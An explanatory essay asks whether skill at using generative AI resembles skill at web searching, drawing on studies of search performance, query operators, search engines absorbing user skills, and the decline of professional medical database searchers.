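# Is using AI well like being good at Google? How skill gaps form around new information tools, and how long they last

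## What does it mean to say that using AI well is like being good at Google?

"Being good at Google" is an everyday phrase for skill at finding things with a web search engine. A skilled searcher picks search terms that bring up useful pages, notices when the results aren't relevant, tries other words, and has some sense of which pages to trust. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people began to compare this skill with skill at using generative AI, programs that produce text, code or images in reply to a typed request, called a *prompt*. Writing good prompts soon became known as "prompt engineering".

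The comparison is useful because researchers have had longer to study older tools. Web search engines date from the 1990s, and spreadsheets and office computers are older still, while chatbots have been around for about four years. Researchers have had time to see who did well with each of the older tools, whether skill with the tool was the reason, and whether anyone earned more for it. If AI really is like search, much of what happened to skilled searchers will also happen to skilled AI users.

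Many people seem to have made the comparison independently, and they use it to make opposite points. Seth Godin, who writes about marketing, made it within weeks of ChatGPT's release in *Prompt engineering* (2022) on Seth's Blog. Godin moved from bosses telling workers what to do, to "typing the right things into Google", to a new gap between people stumbling around with "silly short prompts" and people who were working out how to write excellent ones. Godin meant this as encouragement, since better instructions get better results. Aaron Kwittken, founder of the public relations software company PRophet, was similarly reassuring in WorkLife (2023), recalling that everyone had taken a little while to figure out what to put into Google.

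The dismissive version of the comparison appears in a comment on *Is working with AI a job skill?*, an undated post by the software developer Halpern. Halpern wondered what the skill consists of and how anyone could teach it. The commenter, Ava Nichols, replied that it is a skill "Only as much as 'Googling' is/was a skill". Nichols called both skills "vitally important" but found it laughable to separate either from the job it serves.

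By 2026, another version of the comparison treated using AI like Google as a beginner's habit. In *How to Actually Use AI in 2026*, Harvey (2026) complained that most people still use ChatGPT the way they used Google in 2005, typing a question, taking the answer and closing the tab.

### Four claims in one comparison

People who say that AI skill is like Google skill may be asserting any of these:

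1. People who use the same AI tool differ a great deal in their results.
2. The difference comes from skill with the tool, and people can learn that skill.
3. Employers do not pay for the skill.
4. The skill stops mattering as the tool improves and everyone learns.

Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. Godin's argument depends only on the first two. Nichols seems to accept that the skill matters but doubt that it has a market value of its own. Another commenter under Halpern's post made only the last claim, that the skill is temporary.

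A *performance gap* is the difference in results between people who use the same tool for the same task. The tool and task must be the same because a person with a better model or an easier task may do better without any skill. Researchers who timed people searching the web found wide differences in speed, so the comparison between using AI and using Google has at least some basis.

Knowing that users differ does not explain why they do. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, argued in October 2026 that large language models (the programs behind chatbots) are automation rather than tools, because nobody can wield them. If he is right, there is no skill to learn and the comparison with Google fails. Huahai (2026), in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*, replied with the example of a programmer who asks a model to explain unfamiliar code, challenges the explanation,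 inspects the source, tests the change that the model proposes, rejects it and asks again. The result plainly depends on the programmer, which seems enough to answer Hickey. But by Huahai's own account, this process requires knowing what to ask, what evidence matters and when the answer is wrong, and for a programmer that is mostly knowledge of programming rather than of AI.

*Tool-specific skill* is knowledge of one tool's commands and quirks, such as knowing that quotation marks make a search engine look for an exact phrase. It is of little use without that tool. *Complementary knowledge* is knowledge of the subject or the work, which makes a tool's output more useful. An example is a spreadsheet user's knowledge of accounting.

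Much of what passes for AI skill is not obviously specific to AI tools. A contributor to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, noticed that supposedly advanced prompting techniques, such as telling the model to reread or showing it examples of good and bad output, are what a teacher would do with a student who was stuck. An experienced teacher already has this skill before first using a chatbot and keeps it after they stop. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), researchers credited fluent users with metacognition, the habit of thinking about one's own thinking, and reported that practice improves it. Their finding supports the claim that people learn to use AI well, but somewhat weakens the claim that they learn it by using the tool.

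Others emphasize skill at the job itself. Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the workforce, told Fortune (2026) in February that getting an AI to code a new spreadsheet tracker is good practice but unlikely to make anyone much better at their work. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026), Lichtenberg reported that the MIT economist David Autor warned young professionals about an "illusion of competence". The phrase fits a user who writes good prompts but cannot tell when the answer is bad.

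Even if people can learn the skill, teachers may not know what to teach. Justin Reich, who now studies education technology at MIT, began teaching high-school students to search the web in 2003. Library experts then recommended checklists, so his students looked for citations and an "about" page, preferred .org addresses to .com ones, and avoided Wikipedia. In *What past education technology failures can teach us about the future*, an article on the website of the radio station AM 920 The Answer, Reich recalls that this approach seemed reasonable and evidence-informed at the time. He now thinks the early guidance on web literacy left schools with bad advice that persists, according to MIT News. Confident lessons in prompting AI may deserve some of the same suspicion.

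People who take up a new tool early may also do better for reasons unrelated to learning. They may be keener, better educated or already better at their jobs. *Selection* is the error of crediting a tool with an advantage its users would have had anyway, and it is the main reason a simple comparison of users with non-users proves so little.

Pay is a separate matter from results. A *pay premium* is the extra pay that goes with having or using a skill, after allowing for other differences between workers, such as education and experience. The decline of prompt engineering as an occupation gives some initial support to the claim that employers do not pay a premium for AI skills. Allison Shrivastava, an economist at the jobs site Indeed, told Fortune (2025) that prompting was a good skill to have but "not an entire title", and searches for such roles on Indeed peaked as early as April 2023.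 But a skill can raise pay within other jobs without becoming a job title. Hale (2026), in *'That is the wrong model for the AI era'*, reported that most employers would pay a premium, and some job advertisements do offer more for AI skills. Neither fact establishes a pay premium as defined here, because neither allows for differences between the workers who get those jobs and those who don't. The employers in Hale's report also expect basic AI skills of everyone, so any premium must be for something beyond the basics.

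The remaining claim is that the skill fades. AI is a *general-purpose tool*, meaning that it is useful for many kinds of work, keeps improving, and prompts changes in how people work. Economists call such tools general-purpose technologies, and their usual example is electricity. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called AI a "very weird" one in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted on his blog. Search engines also fit the definition, though less dramatically. Because the tool keeps changing, knowledge of its quirks can go out of date even if the user forgets nothing.

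*In defense of prompt engineering* (Willison, 2023) disagrees with the argument that prompting skill will quickly become obsolete as language models get better, so that time spent learning it is useful only briefly. Jaime Teevan, Microsoft's chief scientist, was more sympathetic to that argument. In *Microsoft's chief scientist* (2024), Teevan warned that a prompt strategy that works well today might not work tomorrow, and wanted the software to take over part of the job. Most people leave out context when they first ask for something. Teevan argued that if someone wants a slide deck, the AI should find out more about what they want before making it, as a colleague would by asking who the audience is. A user of such a program no longer needs to know to mention the audience in the prompt.

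Some tricks for using AI haven't lasted. In *Will There Be Timeless Rules for Using AI Effectively?*, alexledger recalls that people used to compliment the AI to get better work out of it, which apparently stopped working within about a year. He also lists search habits that lasted for two decades, such as choosing good keywords, checking sources and spotting advertisements. Of these three, only choosing keywords has much to do with the search engine.

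*AGI Is Already Here*, an essay in The Algorithmic Bridge from when OpenAI's research assistant Deep Research was new, takes the opposite view, that prompting matters more as models improve. The essay says the writer's earlier expectation, that better models would guess what people meant, was wrong, or at least premature. It plots the quality of a model's answers against the quality of the prompt as an S-shaped curve. The curve is flat for poor prompts, where the answer depends mostly on the model, then climbs steeply and flattens again when the model reaches its limit. Each new model shifts the whole curve up, far enough that a novice with the new model beats an expert with the old one. The steep part also gets longer, so the gap between novices and experts using the same new model grows.

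The author acknowledges having no data for these curves, but they help show that "the skill fades" can mean either that existing expertise becomes obsolete or that the performance gap between users narrows. A better model can make last year's expertise useless and still widen the gap.

### Access, use, results and pay

Two people can differ in their access to the tool, in how much they use it and what they use it for, in the results they get, or in what they earn. Much of the older literature began with access. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap* (Morisco, 2026) traces the line of thought from the knowledge gap hypothesis, that the spread of information tends to increase social inequalities, to research on the "digital divide", which concentrated on unequal access. Governments have also spent money on access. The United States committed $42.45 billion to a single grant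 programme for extending broadband, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticises its assumption that access alone is enough.

*“Just Ask Claude” Is A Rare And Valuable Skill* (Mills, 2026) is a comic essay about why people bring Mills questions they could put to an AI model such as Anthropic's Claude. Some do not pay for the premium version and so would get a worse answer, which is a gap in access. Some object to AI on environmental grounds and will not use it, which is a gap in use. Another friend has the paid version and is happy to use it, but simply asks it for good restaurants nearby. Mills would set the model's effort to high, direct it to the local Reddit forum, and have it check the reviewers' accounts for fakes. This is a gap in results, and it comes partly from knowing that restaurant reviews can be fake, which is not knowledge about AI. One of Mills's readers replied that even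 the free models are strong now and that most people just don't know what they are missing. If so, use matters more than access here.

People can also use AI in a shallow way. *Learn foundational prompting techniques in AI Prompting For Everyone!*, by the teacher of a 2026 course, observes that some people still mainly ask short questions, even though models can search the web, read many documents and think for minutes.

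None of Mills's friends pays for the help, and pay doesn't necessarily follow from any of the rest. A survey that finds higher earnings among daily AI users compares use with pay, but doesn't measure the results people get from using AI.

### Two analysts

An invented example shows the difference between results and pay. Nadia and Ruth are market analysts at the same company, and each earns $2,000 for a 40-hour week. Both use the same AI model to write reports on competitors' prices. Their reports are equally good, but Ruth takes ten hours to write one and Nadia takes five, so Ruth finishes four a week and Nadia finishes eight. If each report is worth $750 to the company, Ruth produces $3,000 of value a week and Nadia produces $6,000.

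Access and use are equal here, and there is a performance gap of two to one. Whether Nadia can earn more depends on what it would cost the company to get the same work some other way. Suppose her speed comes entirely from a method: she gives the model an earlier report to imitate, a fixed outline, and an instruction to list every price it could not confirm. Anyone can learn this in a week. The company can then take Ruth off her reports for one week, lose $3,000 of work, and have two analysts who write eight reports each from then on. Spread over 50 working weeks, the training costs $60 a week, or 3% of Nadia's pay. If Nadia holds out for much more than that, training somebody else is cheaper. Rival employers can do the same sum, so they will not bid her pay up either. And since the training pays for itself within a week of Ruth's return, the company has every reason to do it whether or not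 Nadia asks for a raise. (If the company only wants four reports a week from each of them, even the $6,000 is imaginary until somebody finds Nadia other work.)

This is awkward for people who sell AI skill as both valuable and easy. PIAIC's *AI Prompting in 2026*, a crash course, attributes the gap between novices and power users to habits that "anyone can learn in an afternoon". According to O'Reilly, Anant Agarwal, an MIT professor and a founder of the online education platform edX, called prompt engineering the most important skill anyone could learn and said the basics take two hours. The skill might be very useful without raising anyone's salary, because a skill that everyone can learn in two hours will not stay scarce.

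In another version of the story, Nadia earns $2,400 and Ruth earns $2,000. Nadia spent eight years as a buyer for a supermarket chain, and the company was already paying her 20% more before either of them had used the model, as her old payslips would show. Treating the 20% as a reward for being good with AI would mistake selection for an effect of the model.

The gap is harder to explain if those eight years also make Nadia faster with the model. She can immediately recognise a suspiciously low price as a clearance price and leave it out of the report, while Ruth has to check. One test is to give Ruth all of Nadia's prompts. If Ruth's time falls from ten hours to five, the whole gap was tool-specific skill. If it falls only to eight, the prompts account for two of the five hours, and the other three come from something else, most likely knowledge of the trade. Nadia might well get a lasting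 raise for that knowledge, which Ruth cannot acquire in a week and could still lack after a year of practising prompts. The AI might even make the raise larger if it lets Nadia apply what she knows to twice as many reports.

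## How much better were some people at searching the web, and why?

In the summer and autumn of 2001, Eszter Hargittai, then a doctoral student in sociology at Princeton, sat behind 54 people, one at a time, and watched them look for things on the web. The few researchers who had studied how people search had mostly studied students. Hargittai wanted to know how well ordinary people managed once they had access. *Second-Level Digital Divide* (Hargittai, 2002) found that some managed much better than others. A *second-level digital divide* is a difference in skill or use among people who already have access to the internet.

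### Fifty-four people in New Jersey

Hargittai drew her sample at random from the suburbs of one New Jersey county. Of the people she invited, 64% took part, and each was paid $40. Participants had to go online at least monthly for more than email. They ranged from an 81-year-old shop worker in his first year online to a student who worked in a computer lab and spent 70 hours a week on the web.

Each participant chose a PC or a Mac and a familiar browser, then had to find five things: local cultural events, music to listen to online, a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion, tax forms, and art made by children. There was no time limit. Hargittai gave no hints, not even on spelling, but she urged people to keep trying when they said they couldn't do a task.

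Even so, only half of them (27 people) completed all five tasks. Another 17 completed four, and ten completed three or fewer. Nearly everyone found music and tax forms (94% each), and most found local events (87%) and children's art (85%). Only 61% found a comparison of the candidates' views. People who had looked for campaign information before did a little better on that task (67% succeeded, against 54% of the others).

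The differences in speed were larger. Among the 27 people who found everything, the fastest took two and a half minutes for all five tasks and the slowest took just over 30, a ratio of about twelve to one. This compares the two extremes of a small group, so it overstates the typical difference. Luck also matters on any single task. None of the participants had looked for children's art before, and those who found some took anywhere from 11 seconds to eight minutes. Someone who finds it in 11 seconds has probably made one very good guess. But luck should partly even out over five tasks, so skill could still explain much of the twelvefold gap.

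Younger people did better. Participants in their teens and twenties completed nearly all the tasks and spent about eight minutes on the whole set. Those in their thirties, forties and fifties completed just over four on average and took 14 to 19 minutes. The three people aged 70 or over completed 3.3 on average and took 24 minutes. Men completed slightly more tasks than women and were slightly faster, but neither difference was statistically significant.

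Experience mattered most at the beginning. People who had been online for two years or less completed 3.2 tasks on average, compared with 4.5 both for those with three to six years and for those with seven or more. The most experienced group was still faster than the middle group, at 10.6 minutes against 14.3. People seem to have learned fairly soon to find most things and then kept getting faster. But the newcomers were about twelve years older on average than everyone else, and Hargittai didn't separate the effect of age from that of experience. As she points out, people who took up the web early may also have been more willing to explore, which would explain some of the apparent benefit of experience.

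The sample has other limits. Splitting 54 people by decade of age leaves few in each group. The county was one of the richest in the United States, 89% of participants were White, and about 40% had a graduate degree. A more typical group might well have shown a wider gap.

In a later test of 60 internet users, the more active and experienced ones also did significantly better on complex search tasks, according to *The relationship between internet user type and user performance* (2015). The researchers couldn't identify a single "winning" formula for getting the best results, which may make the skill hard to teach.

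### Did the tricks make the difference?

One obvious possible reason some people searched better is that they used *query operators*, symbols or words that tell a search engine how to treat the search terms. AND finds pages that contain both terms, and OR finds pages that contain either. A plus sign means that the next word must appear, and quotation marks search for an exact phrase. University libraries taught people to use operators, and the search engines' own help pages recommended them, but only about one searcher in ten used them. If skill at searching was mostly specific to the tool, it should show up in the use of operators.

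At first sight, people who used search operators seem to have been better at searching the web. White and Morris (2007), in *Investigating the Querying and Browsing Behavior of Advanced Search Engine Users*, studied logs of people's queries and what they did next. They classed people who used operators as advanced, and found that these users differed markedly from the rest, including in how successfully they searched. The two Microsoft researchers also patented the idea. Their patent, *Identification and use of web searcher expertise* (Morris and White, 2011), describes people who use operators as finding pages more relevant to their queries, and treats operator use as a simple signal of a skilled searcher.

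But this comparison is between people, and those who use operators may differ from those who don't in many other ways. A test like the one proposed for Nadia and Ruth could be run in reverse for search, by removing the operators from skilled searchers' queries and checking whether the results get worse.

In *Coverage, Relevance, and Ranking*, Eastman and Jansen (2003) took 100 real queries from the log of the Excite search engine, 25 for each of the four operators above, after discarding any with mistakes such as a missing quotation mark. In March 2002 they ran every query on AOL, Google and MSN, once as the searcher had written it and once without its operators, for a total of 600 searches. Four reviewers then judged the relevance of the top ten results from each search, 5,748 documents in all.

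The queries with operators returned 1,676 relevant results, and the same queries without them returned 1,652, a difference of one result for every twelve or thirteen searches. Operators improved the results in 77 of the 300 pairs of searches and made them worse in 80. In the other 143, both searches did equally well.

Most of the operators made no significant difference on any of the engines, but quotation marks raised the number of relevant results in AOL's top ten from 5.0 to 6.6. On Google, OR lowered that number from 6.9 to 5.7, probably because Google otherwise looked for pages with all of the words, and OR let in pages with only one of them. On MSN, adding AND, which should narrow a search, raised the average number of matching pages from about 57,000 to 483,000. Eastman and Jansen concluded that nobody could use operators effectively without understanding the particular engine, and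 wondered whether it was realistic to expect that of searchers.

Misuse doesn't seem to explain why the operators helped so little. In *The appropriate (and inappropriate) use of query operators*, Eastman and Jansen (2004) went back to the same queries and found that most of the operators made sense for the query.

So operator users searched more successfully, even though the operators themselves did little for their searches. Suppose, for illustration, that operator users succeed in 70 searches out of 100 and everyone else in 50, a difference of 20 points. If operator users would still succeed in 69 without the operators, then operators account for one point of the difference, and something else about these people or their searches accounts for the other 19.

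Much of that something else is probably the choice of words. Eastman and Jansen removed the operators but kept the words, and "silver hydrogen electrode diagram" is a good query with or without AND. They also cite an earlier experiment, by Lucas and Topi, in which the words could change. In that experiment, the experts' queries brought up more relevant results than the naive ones, and the main causes of the difference were the choice of terms and badly formed queries.

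The patent lists further habits of skilled searchers. They write longer queries, look further down the list of results, spend less time on each page they open and wander off the trail less often. Someone with all these habits would do well without ever typing a plus sign. Operators would then be a marker of skill, useful for picking out good searchers but no great help to anyone who copied them. (Economists ran into the same problem with office computers when they noticed that people who used pencils at work also earned more.)

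This reading has some weak points. White and Morris studied searches made several years after Eastman and Jansen's, and they included the browsing that followed each query, not just the first ten results. Eastman and Jansen tested only 25 queries per operator, so they could easily have missed smaller benefits. On MSN, quotation marks raised the number of relevant results from 4.9 to 6.4, and even this narrowly missed statistical significance. They also didn't test NOT or combinations of operators. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that operators were useless. But even if quotation marks helped on the weaker engines, they can't account for much of a twelvefold gap in speed.

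### What search engines took over

*Absorption by the tool* happens when a new version does for every user what only skilled users could do before. This was already happening in web search in 2002, which is one reason removing the operators did so little harm.

One query in Eastman and Jansen's sample, "+gemstone +madeira +citrene +refraction", shows how much searchers had to learn. Madeira citrine is a reddish variety of the gem citrine, so this person presumably wanted to know how it bends light. They knew about the plus sign and the word "refraction", but they misspelled "citrine". The plus sign made the mistake worse because it required results to contain the misspelling.

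A search engine that only matched words would return the pages containing them in no useful order, so a skilled searcher would use operators to narrow the results. An engine with relevance ranking gives each page a score and sorts the results by it. A page scores higher if it contains all of the words, and higher still if they appear together, so the pages that AND or quotation marks would have picked out are already at the top of the list. The other pages are still listed, but this hardly matters, since about 80% of searchers never looked past the first ten results.

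Ranking also did things that no searcher could have done. Engines could take account of which pages linked to which, and as Eastman and Jansen point out, this information wasn't available to the person writing the query. Their own figures suggest how much it was worth to have a good ranking system. Google returned an average of 7.3 relevant results in the top ten for queries without operators. AOL returned 5.2 for queries with them. A novice typing plain words into Google would therefore have done better than an operator user on AOL, much like the novice with a new AI model who beats the expert with an old one. (The reviewers knew which engine they were judging, so some of Google's lead could be bias.)

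Spelling correction helps a person who types "citrene" instead of "citrine", which ranking alone can't do. A search engine can learn corrections from its users. If many people type "citrene", get poor results and then type "citrine", the log of their searches contains the correction. The engine can then suggest "citrine" to the next person who types "citrene", or search for it automatically.

Query suggestions help earlier, while the searcher is still deciding what to type. An engine can complete a half-typed query using queries that other people have run. Boxes and Arrows' *Novices orienteer, experts teleport*, an article for web designers, explains that this helps beginners in particular because people are better at picking a workable option from a list than at composing a query from nothing. In the patent, Morris and White also proposed showing novices alternative queries based on those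 of skilled searchers, and ranking a page higher if skilled searchers often visited it. Microsoft may never have built this system, but it is a literal example of absorption, since the engine would record what skilled searchers do and use it to help novices.

Later engines also began matching pages by meaning as well as wording. Someone who asks how much citrine bends light can now reach a page that only uses the term "refractive index". People who knew about gems or optics used to have a head start because they knew that term. Engines now supply some of that subject knowledge, in addition to knowledge of how to search.

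People who had lacked the skill gained the most from all these changes. An expert who already spelled "citrine" correctly gained nothing from the spelling correction. The changes should therefore have narrowed the performance gap, at least in the parts of searching they affected. They also made lessons in search operators harder to justify. Eastman and Jansen thought most users were doing fine without them, and such training could reasonably be left to information professionals, who searched for a living.

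### What was left for the searcher

By the end of that decade the big search engines ranked results well, corrected spelling and suggested queries, but people still differed widely in what they could do with them. For *Internet Skills Performance Tests* (2011), van Deursen and van Dijk gave health-related tasks to 88 Dutch adults between November 2009 and February 2010. They sorted the tasks into four types of skill, which they had defined in *Measuring Digital Skills* (2008).

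| Type of skill | What it covers | Average share of tasks completed | People who completed every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Working a browser, a search box or an online form | 73% | 28% |
| Formal | Finding one's way within and between websites | 73% | 39% |
| Information | Choosing where to look, wording a query, selecting and evaluating what comes up | 50% | 13% |
| Strategic | Using information from several sources to make a decision or reach a goal | 35% | 20% |

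One strategic task was to find out whether to give a three-year-old boy supplements of vitamins A and D. A search engine can easily find pages about vitamins and small children, but the searcher still has to work out which pages apply to this child, notice where they conflict, and decide. Of the 88 participants, 39 completed neither of the two strategic tasks.

The percentages alone are not enough to conclude that people are better at pressing buttons than at thinking. The strategic tasks were much longer, with participants spending about 27 minutes on the two of them, compared with seven minutes on all eight operational tasks. Anyone who struggled with the browser was also likely to fail at the later stages. If the researchers had chosen easier decisions and more obscure browser settings, the results might have been reversed.

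*Internet skills and the digital divide* (van Deursen and van Dijk, 2011) reported two studies of this kind. Education made a difference to all four types of skill, while age made a significant difference only to operational and formal skills. The young had no significant advantage in information and strategic skills, which suggests that these are different in kind from the other two. Similarly, *Primary School Children's Internet Skills* (van Deursen, Görzig and colleagues, 2014) found that Dutch pupils had sufficient operational and formal skills but insufficient information and strategic ones. Growing up with the web apparently teaches people to operate it, but they have to learn information and strategic skills elsewhere.

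*Perceived and Performed eHealth Literacy* reports a similar but smaller drop in another performance test on health tasks. Participants succeeded at 83% of the tasks that involved obtaining information and 58% of those that involved applying it.

#### Knowing the subject

Some of what people learn elsewhere is knowledge of the subject they are searching. *The Impact of Technical Domain Expertise on Search Behavior and Task Outcome* (2015) explicitly distinguishes expertise in a field from expertise in searching. The two have separate effects, and a small study of nurses gives some idea of what each contributes.

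*Patterns of Information Seeking on the Web* (2003) describes how nurses, grouped by their knowledge of osteoporosis and of the web, looked for information about the disease. Those who knew little about either searched breadth-first, sampling many pages rather than following one trail in depth, and did little or nothing to evaluate what they found. Nurses who knew about osteoporosis but not the web searched the same way, but used their knowledge of the disease to evaluate the information more thoroughly. Web experts who knew little about osteoporosis followed some trails in depth and tried to evaluate what they found, but lacked the knowledge of the disease needed to check it. As with the two analysts, prompts could pass on the web experience but not the knowledge of osteoporosis.

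In *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior* (2009), White, Dumais and Teevan looked for the effect on a much larger scale, comparing the search logs of people with and without expertise in medicine, finance, law or computer science. Experts searched differently from people with little knowledge of the field. According to *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025), they succeeded mainly by rewording their queries often, using terms specific to the field.

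That explanation affects how long the experts' advantage could last. If experts succeed because they know the right terms, a search engine that connects everyday words to technical ones removes part of their advantage. It doesn't help anyone tell a sound page from a plausible bad one, which is where the nurses' knowledge of osteoporosis was useful. Search engines could probably replace more subject knowledge than it seems, but the knowledge used to judge pages was harder to replace than the knowledge used to choose search terms.

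#### Judging sources and choosing questions

Many people hardly judge sources at all. Van Deursen and van Dijk cite research in which most users focused on finding information quickly rather than evaluating it, and most explored only the first few links. Good ranking makes this habit less harmful, because the first few links are usually decent. But it may also encourage the habit, which leaves users with little protection when the top result is wrong. Teaching people to judge sources better is also hard, as Justin Reich found with his checklists and his preference for .org addresses.

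Knowing about search operators can also help people recognise when a search someone else suggested is filtered. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) covers 1.4 million different queries that people online had urged others to search for. Only 1.5% contained one of eleven advanced operators, and 92% of those used "site:", which restricts a search to a single website. Someone who follows such a suggestion sees what looks like an ordinary page of Google results, all from one outlet. Google doesn't display a message to say that a filter is on, so a person who has never learned the operator may not realise. These queries aren't a sample of ordinary searching, so the 1.5% can't be compared with the one in ten from 2001.

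Choosing what to look for is harder to measure, because researchers make that choice in nearly every test. Hargittai told her participants to find a site comparing the candidates' views on abortion, and 39% failed. A voter at home has to think of looking for such a comparison. Query suggestions can help a little, but only after the voter has started typing something related.

#### Has the gap closed?

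Nobody seems to have repeated Hargittai's test on ordinary searchers in the 2020s, so it isn't clear how much of the twelvefold gap remains. Some of the difference by age has probably disappeared, because the teenagers in her sample, who all found everything, are now in their forties, and few people are still in their first two years online.

Differences in how people worded their queries may have lasted longer. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* reviews a study in which older adults copied more of their search terms from the question, added fewer of their own and took longer to finish. In another, people who weren't native speakers of English had trouble wording queries for English pages. Modern search engines should handle badly worded queries better than the engines of 2001 did. Finding out whether they do so well enough for slow searchers to match fast ones would require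 another set of timed tasks, preferably including some where the first result is wrong.

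## What happened to people who were paid to search?

Eastman and Jansen thought search operators could be left to information professionals. In the 1970s, such professionals did almost all online searching, mostly for other people. Ojala (2023) recalls in *Welcome Online Searcher* that when the trade magazine ONLINE began in 1977, librarians were almost the only people who could afford the search services.

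Dialog was a commercial service that offered many databases. MEDLINE, from the US National Library of Medicine, indexes articles in biomedical journals. A search produced a list of references, and the library then had to find the articles. Librarians connected to these systems by telephone line and usually paid for the time they spent connected. They typed searches in a command language, and the commands differed enough between services that ONLINE printed a chart of them. The person who wanted the information was called the *end user*, the librarian was the *intermediary*, and the arrangement was *mediated searching*. According to a memoir in Information Today, Ann Van Camp, a medical librarian at Indiana University, may have been the first online searcher in Indiana, using a telex service for hospitals that started in 1970.

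### One search, step by step

Suppose that in 1978 a cardiologist asks the hospital librarian for studies on whether aspirin prevents a second heart attack.

The librarian starts by interviewing the person requesting the search. She asks whether he wants only studies of patients who have already had one attack, whether animal studies would be useful, and how many articles he will actually read.

She then translates his question into Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a fixed list of terms that the National Library of Medicine's indexers use to label articles. The heading for a heart attack is "Myocardial Infarction". Indexers apply it whether an article uses "heart attack", "coronary" or "infarct", so she can search for one heading instead of every synonym. The headings run from broad to narrow, and she has to pick the right level, because "Heart Diseases" would bring in far too many articles.

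Next she plans how to combine the terms. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which librarians still use. They split the question into concepts, list the words and headings for each concept, join those with OR, and join the concepts with AND. The core of her search is "Myocardial Infarction" AND "Aspirin". She does this on paper because she pays for the time once she dials in.

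Online, she learns that 400 articles match. Her connection runs at 300 baud, or about 30 characters a second, so 400 references of 200 characters each would take about 45 minutes to arrive. She limits the search to recent English-language studies of humans and gets 40, which take four or five minutes. If she had found only three, she would have added broader terms with OR.

Most of this is tool-specific skill. The cardiologist has the complementary knowledge of what matters about aspirin and hearts, and some of it doesn't reach the librarian. Tenopir (2008), in *Online Systems for Information Access and Retrieval*, quotes a 1992 textbook's warning that intermediaries lose information because they don't understand the inquiry.

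### How end users took over

F. W. Lancaster, who co-wrote the first textbook on online searching, was already arguing in 1972 that researchers should do their own searches. According to Tenopir, many others met the idea with scorn or trepidation. They may not have had good evidence about what end users could do. In *Users, end‐users, and end‐user searchers of online information*, Farber and Shoham (2002) point out that the industry judged end users' needs and abilities largely by the reactions of library staff, who weren't always the best people to ask.

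Searching got easier and cheaper in stages. In 1982, Dialog and its competitor BRS announced cheaper services, with fewer databases, for people doing their own searches. From the mid-1980s, libraries could buy databases on CD-ROM, which helped end charging by the minute. In 1986, the National Library of Medicine released Grateful Med, a program costing about $25 that searched MEDLINE from a personal computer. Dorsch, Faughnan and Humphreys, in *Grateful Med*, explain that the library's director wanted a search that required no experience with logging on, the command language or MeSH. The user filled in an author, title or subject, and the program connected only when the query was ready. After the user marked useful references, the system suggested MeSH headings for a better search.

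Grateful Med absorbed much of the work the cardiologist's librarian did between the interview and the printout, a decade before most people had used a web search engine. In the 1985 financial year, 630 people had individual login codes for the National Library of Medicine's system. Two years later at least 9,000 did, and by 1996 more than 100,000 did.

In *The rise and fall of the medical mediated searcher*, Atlas (2000) analysed job advertisements published from 1961 to 1996 in MLA News, the Medical Library Association's newsletter. Atlas wanted to see whether the growth of mediated searching led libraries to recruit online searchers, and what happened to that demand when end users began to search for themselves. The advertisements start ten years before MEDLINE, so they cover the period before the job existed as well as its decline. By the end of the 35 years, end-user searching had replaced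 mediated searching as the norm in medical libraries, and librarians were moving into other services.

Menus, discs and a $25 program had displaced mediated searching before the web offered much easier tools. MEDLINE became free online only in 1997, before Google launched. Its use immediately rose tenfold, and most of the new users chose PubMed, which had a simple search box.

Job advertisements are an imperfect measure, though. They count vacancies rather than people employed, and a fall in advertisements for searchers doesn't show whether searchers were ever paid more for their skill. Some employers may also have stopped asking for online searching because they assumed every medical librarian could do it. In that case, librarians would still have used the skill, but it would no longer have distinguished one applicant from another.

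### Were the professionals still better?

*Towards An Optimal Level Of Participation Of The Intermediary*, an experiment from the University of Western Ontario, compared the two groups directly. It involved 34 end users and 22 intermediaries at three academic and three specialist libraries. After one day of training, each end user prepared three questions. The end user searched alone on one, an intermediary searched alone on another, and the two worked together on the third, for a total of 102 searches.

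The intermediaries' searches were the most effective, took the least time online and cost the least in total. But when end users searched alone, they finished sooner overall and were more satisfied, and their searches were more cost-effective by the experiment's measure. Satisfaction with the relevance of the references was highest when the two worked together, which makes sense if one knew the subject and the other knew the system.

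So the professionals were more skilled, but by so little that after a day's training, people got better value from searching alone. Satisfaction is a weak measure, because someone who finds eight good articles can't tell how many they missed. Each person's three questions were also different, which may explain some of the differences in the results.

Part of the professionals' advantage depended on how the services charged. Libraries paid for online searching by the minute, so a quick searcher saved them money. Once a library owned the database on CD-ROM, speed saved almost nothing, and the professionals' skill lost some of its value even though the discs hadn't made end users better searchers. Professionals could still find more of the relevant articles, but most end users didn't need the extra ones.

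Suppose there are 20 useful articles on aspirin and second heart attacks, and the librarian would find 16 of them while the cardiologist would find ten. If the cardiologist only has time to read three, the librarian's extra six help him very little, and he can find his ten that evening without asking anyone. Dorsch and colleagues report that many health professionals relied heavily on abstracts, often because they had no time to obtain and read the papers.

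Demand for specialists can therefore collapse while they are still better than amateurs, once the amateurs' results are cheap and good enough. A reviewer in LLRX's *Update to Researching Medical Literature on the Web* (1999) made a similar judgement about software, finding the free web version of Grateful Med almost as powerful as MEDLINE on Dialog. Tenopir observes that people have never stopped arguing over whether professionals search better than end users. Outside a few special libraries, people expect to do their own searching.

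### Teaching, and the searches that remained

Many of the searchers became teachers. By 1985, librarians at many medical schools were teaching students and staff to search with commands. Others took Grateful Med to rural clinics, along with portable computers that weighed twenty pounds and hundreds of feet of telephone and extension cord. Teaching raised librarians' status even as it reduced the need for them to search. It also led some of them into medical schools' courses on evaluating evidence.

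Mediated searching never disappeared completely. Some clinicians had no computer or no time, and in some rural hospitals the medical records staff did the searching for everyone else. *Developing a code of practice for literature searching in health sciences* describes it as a continuing practice in health libraries, with very little published guidance.

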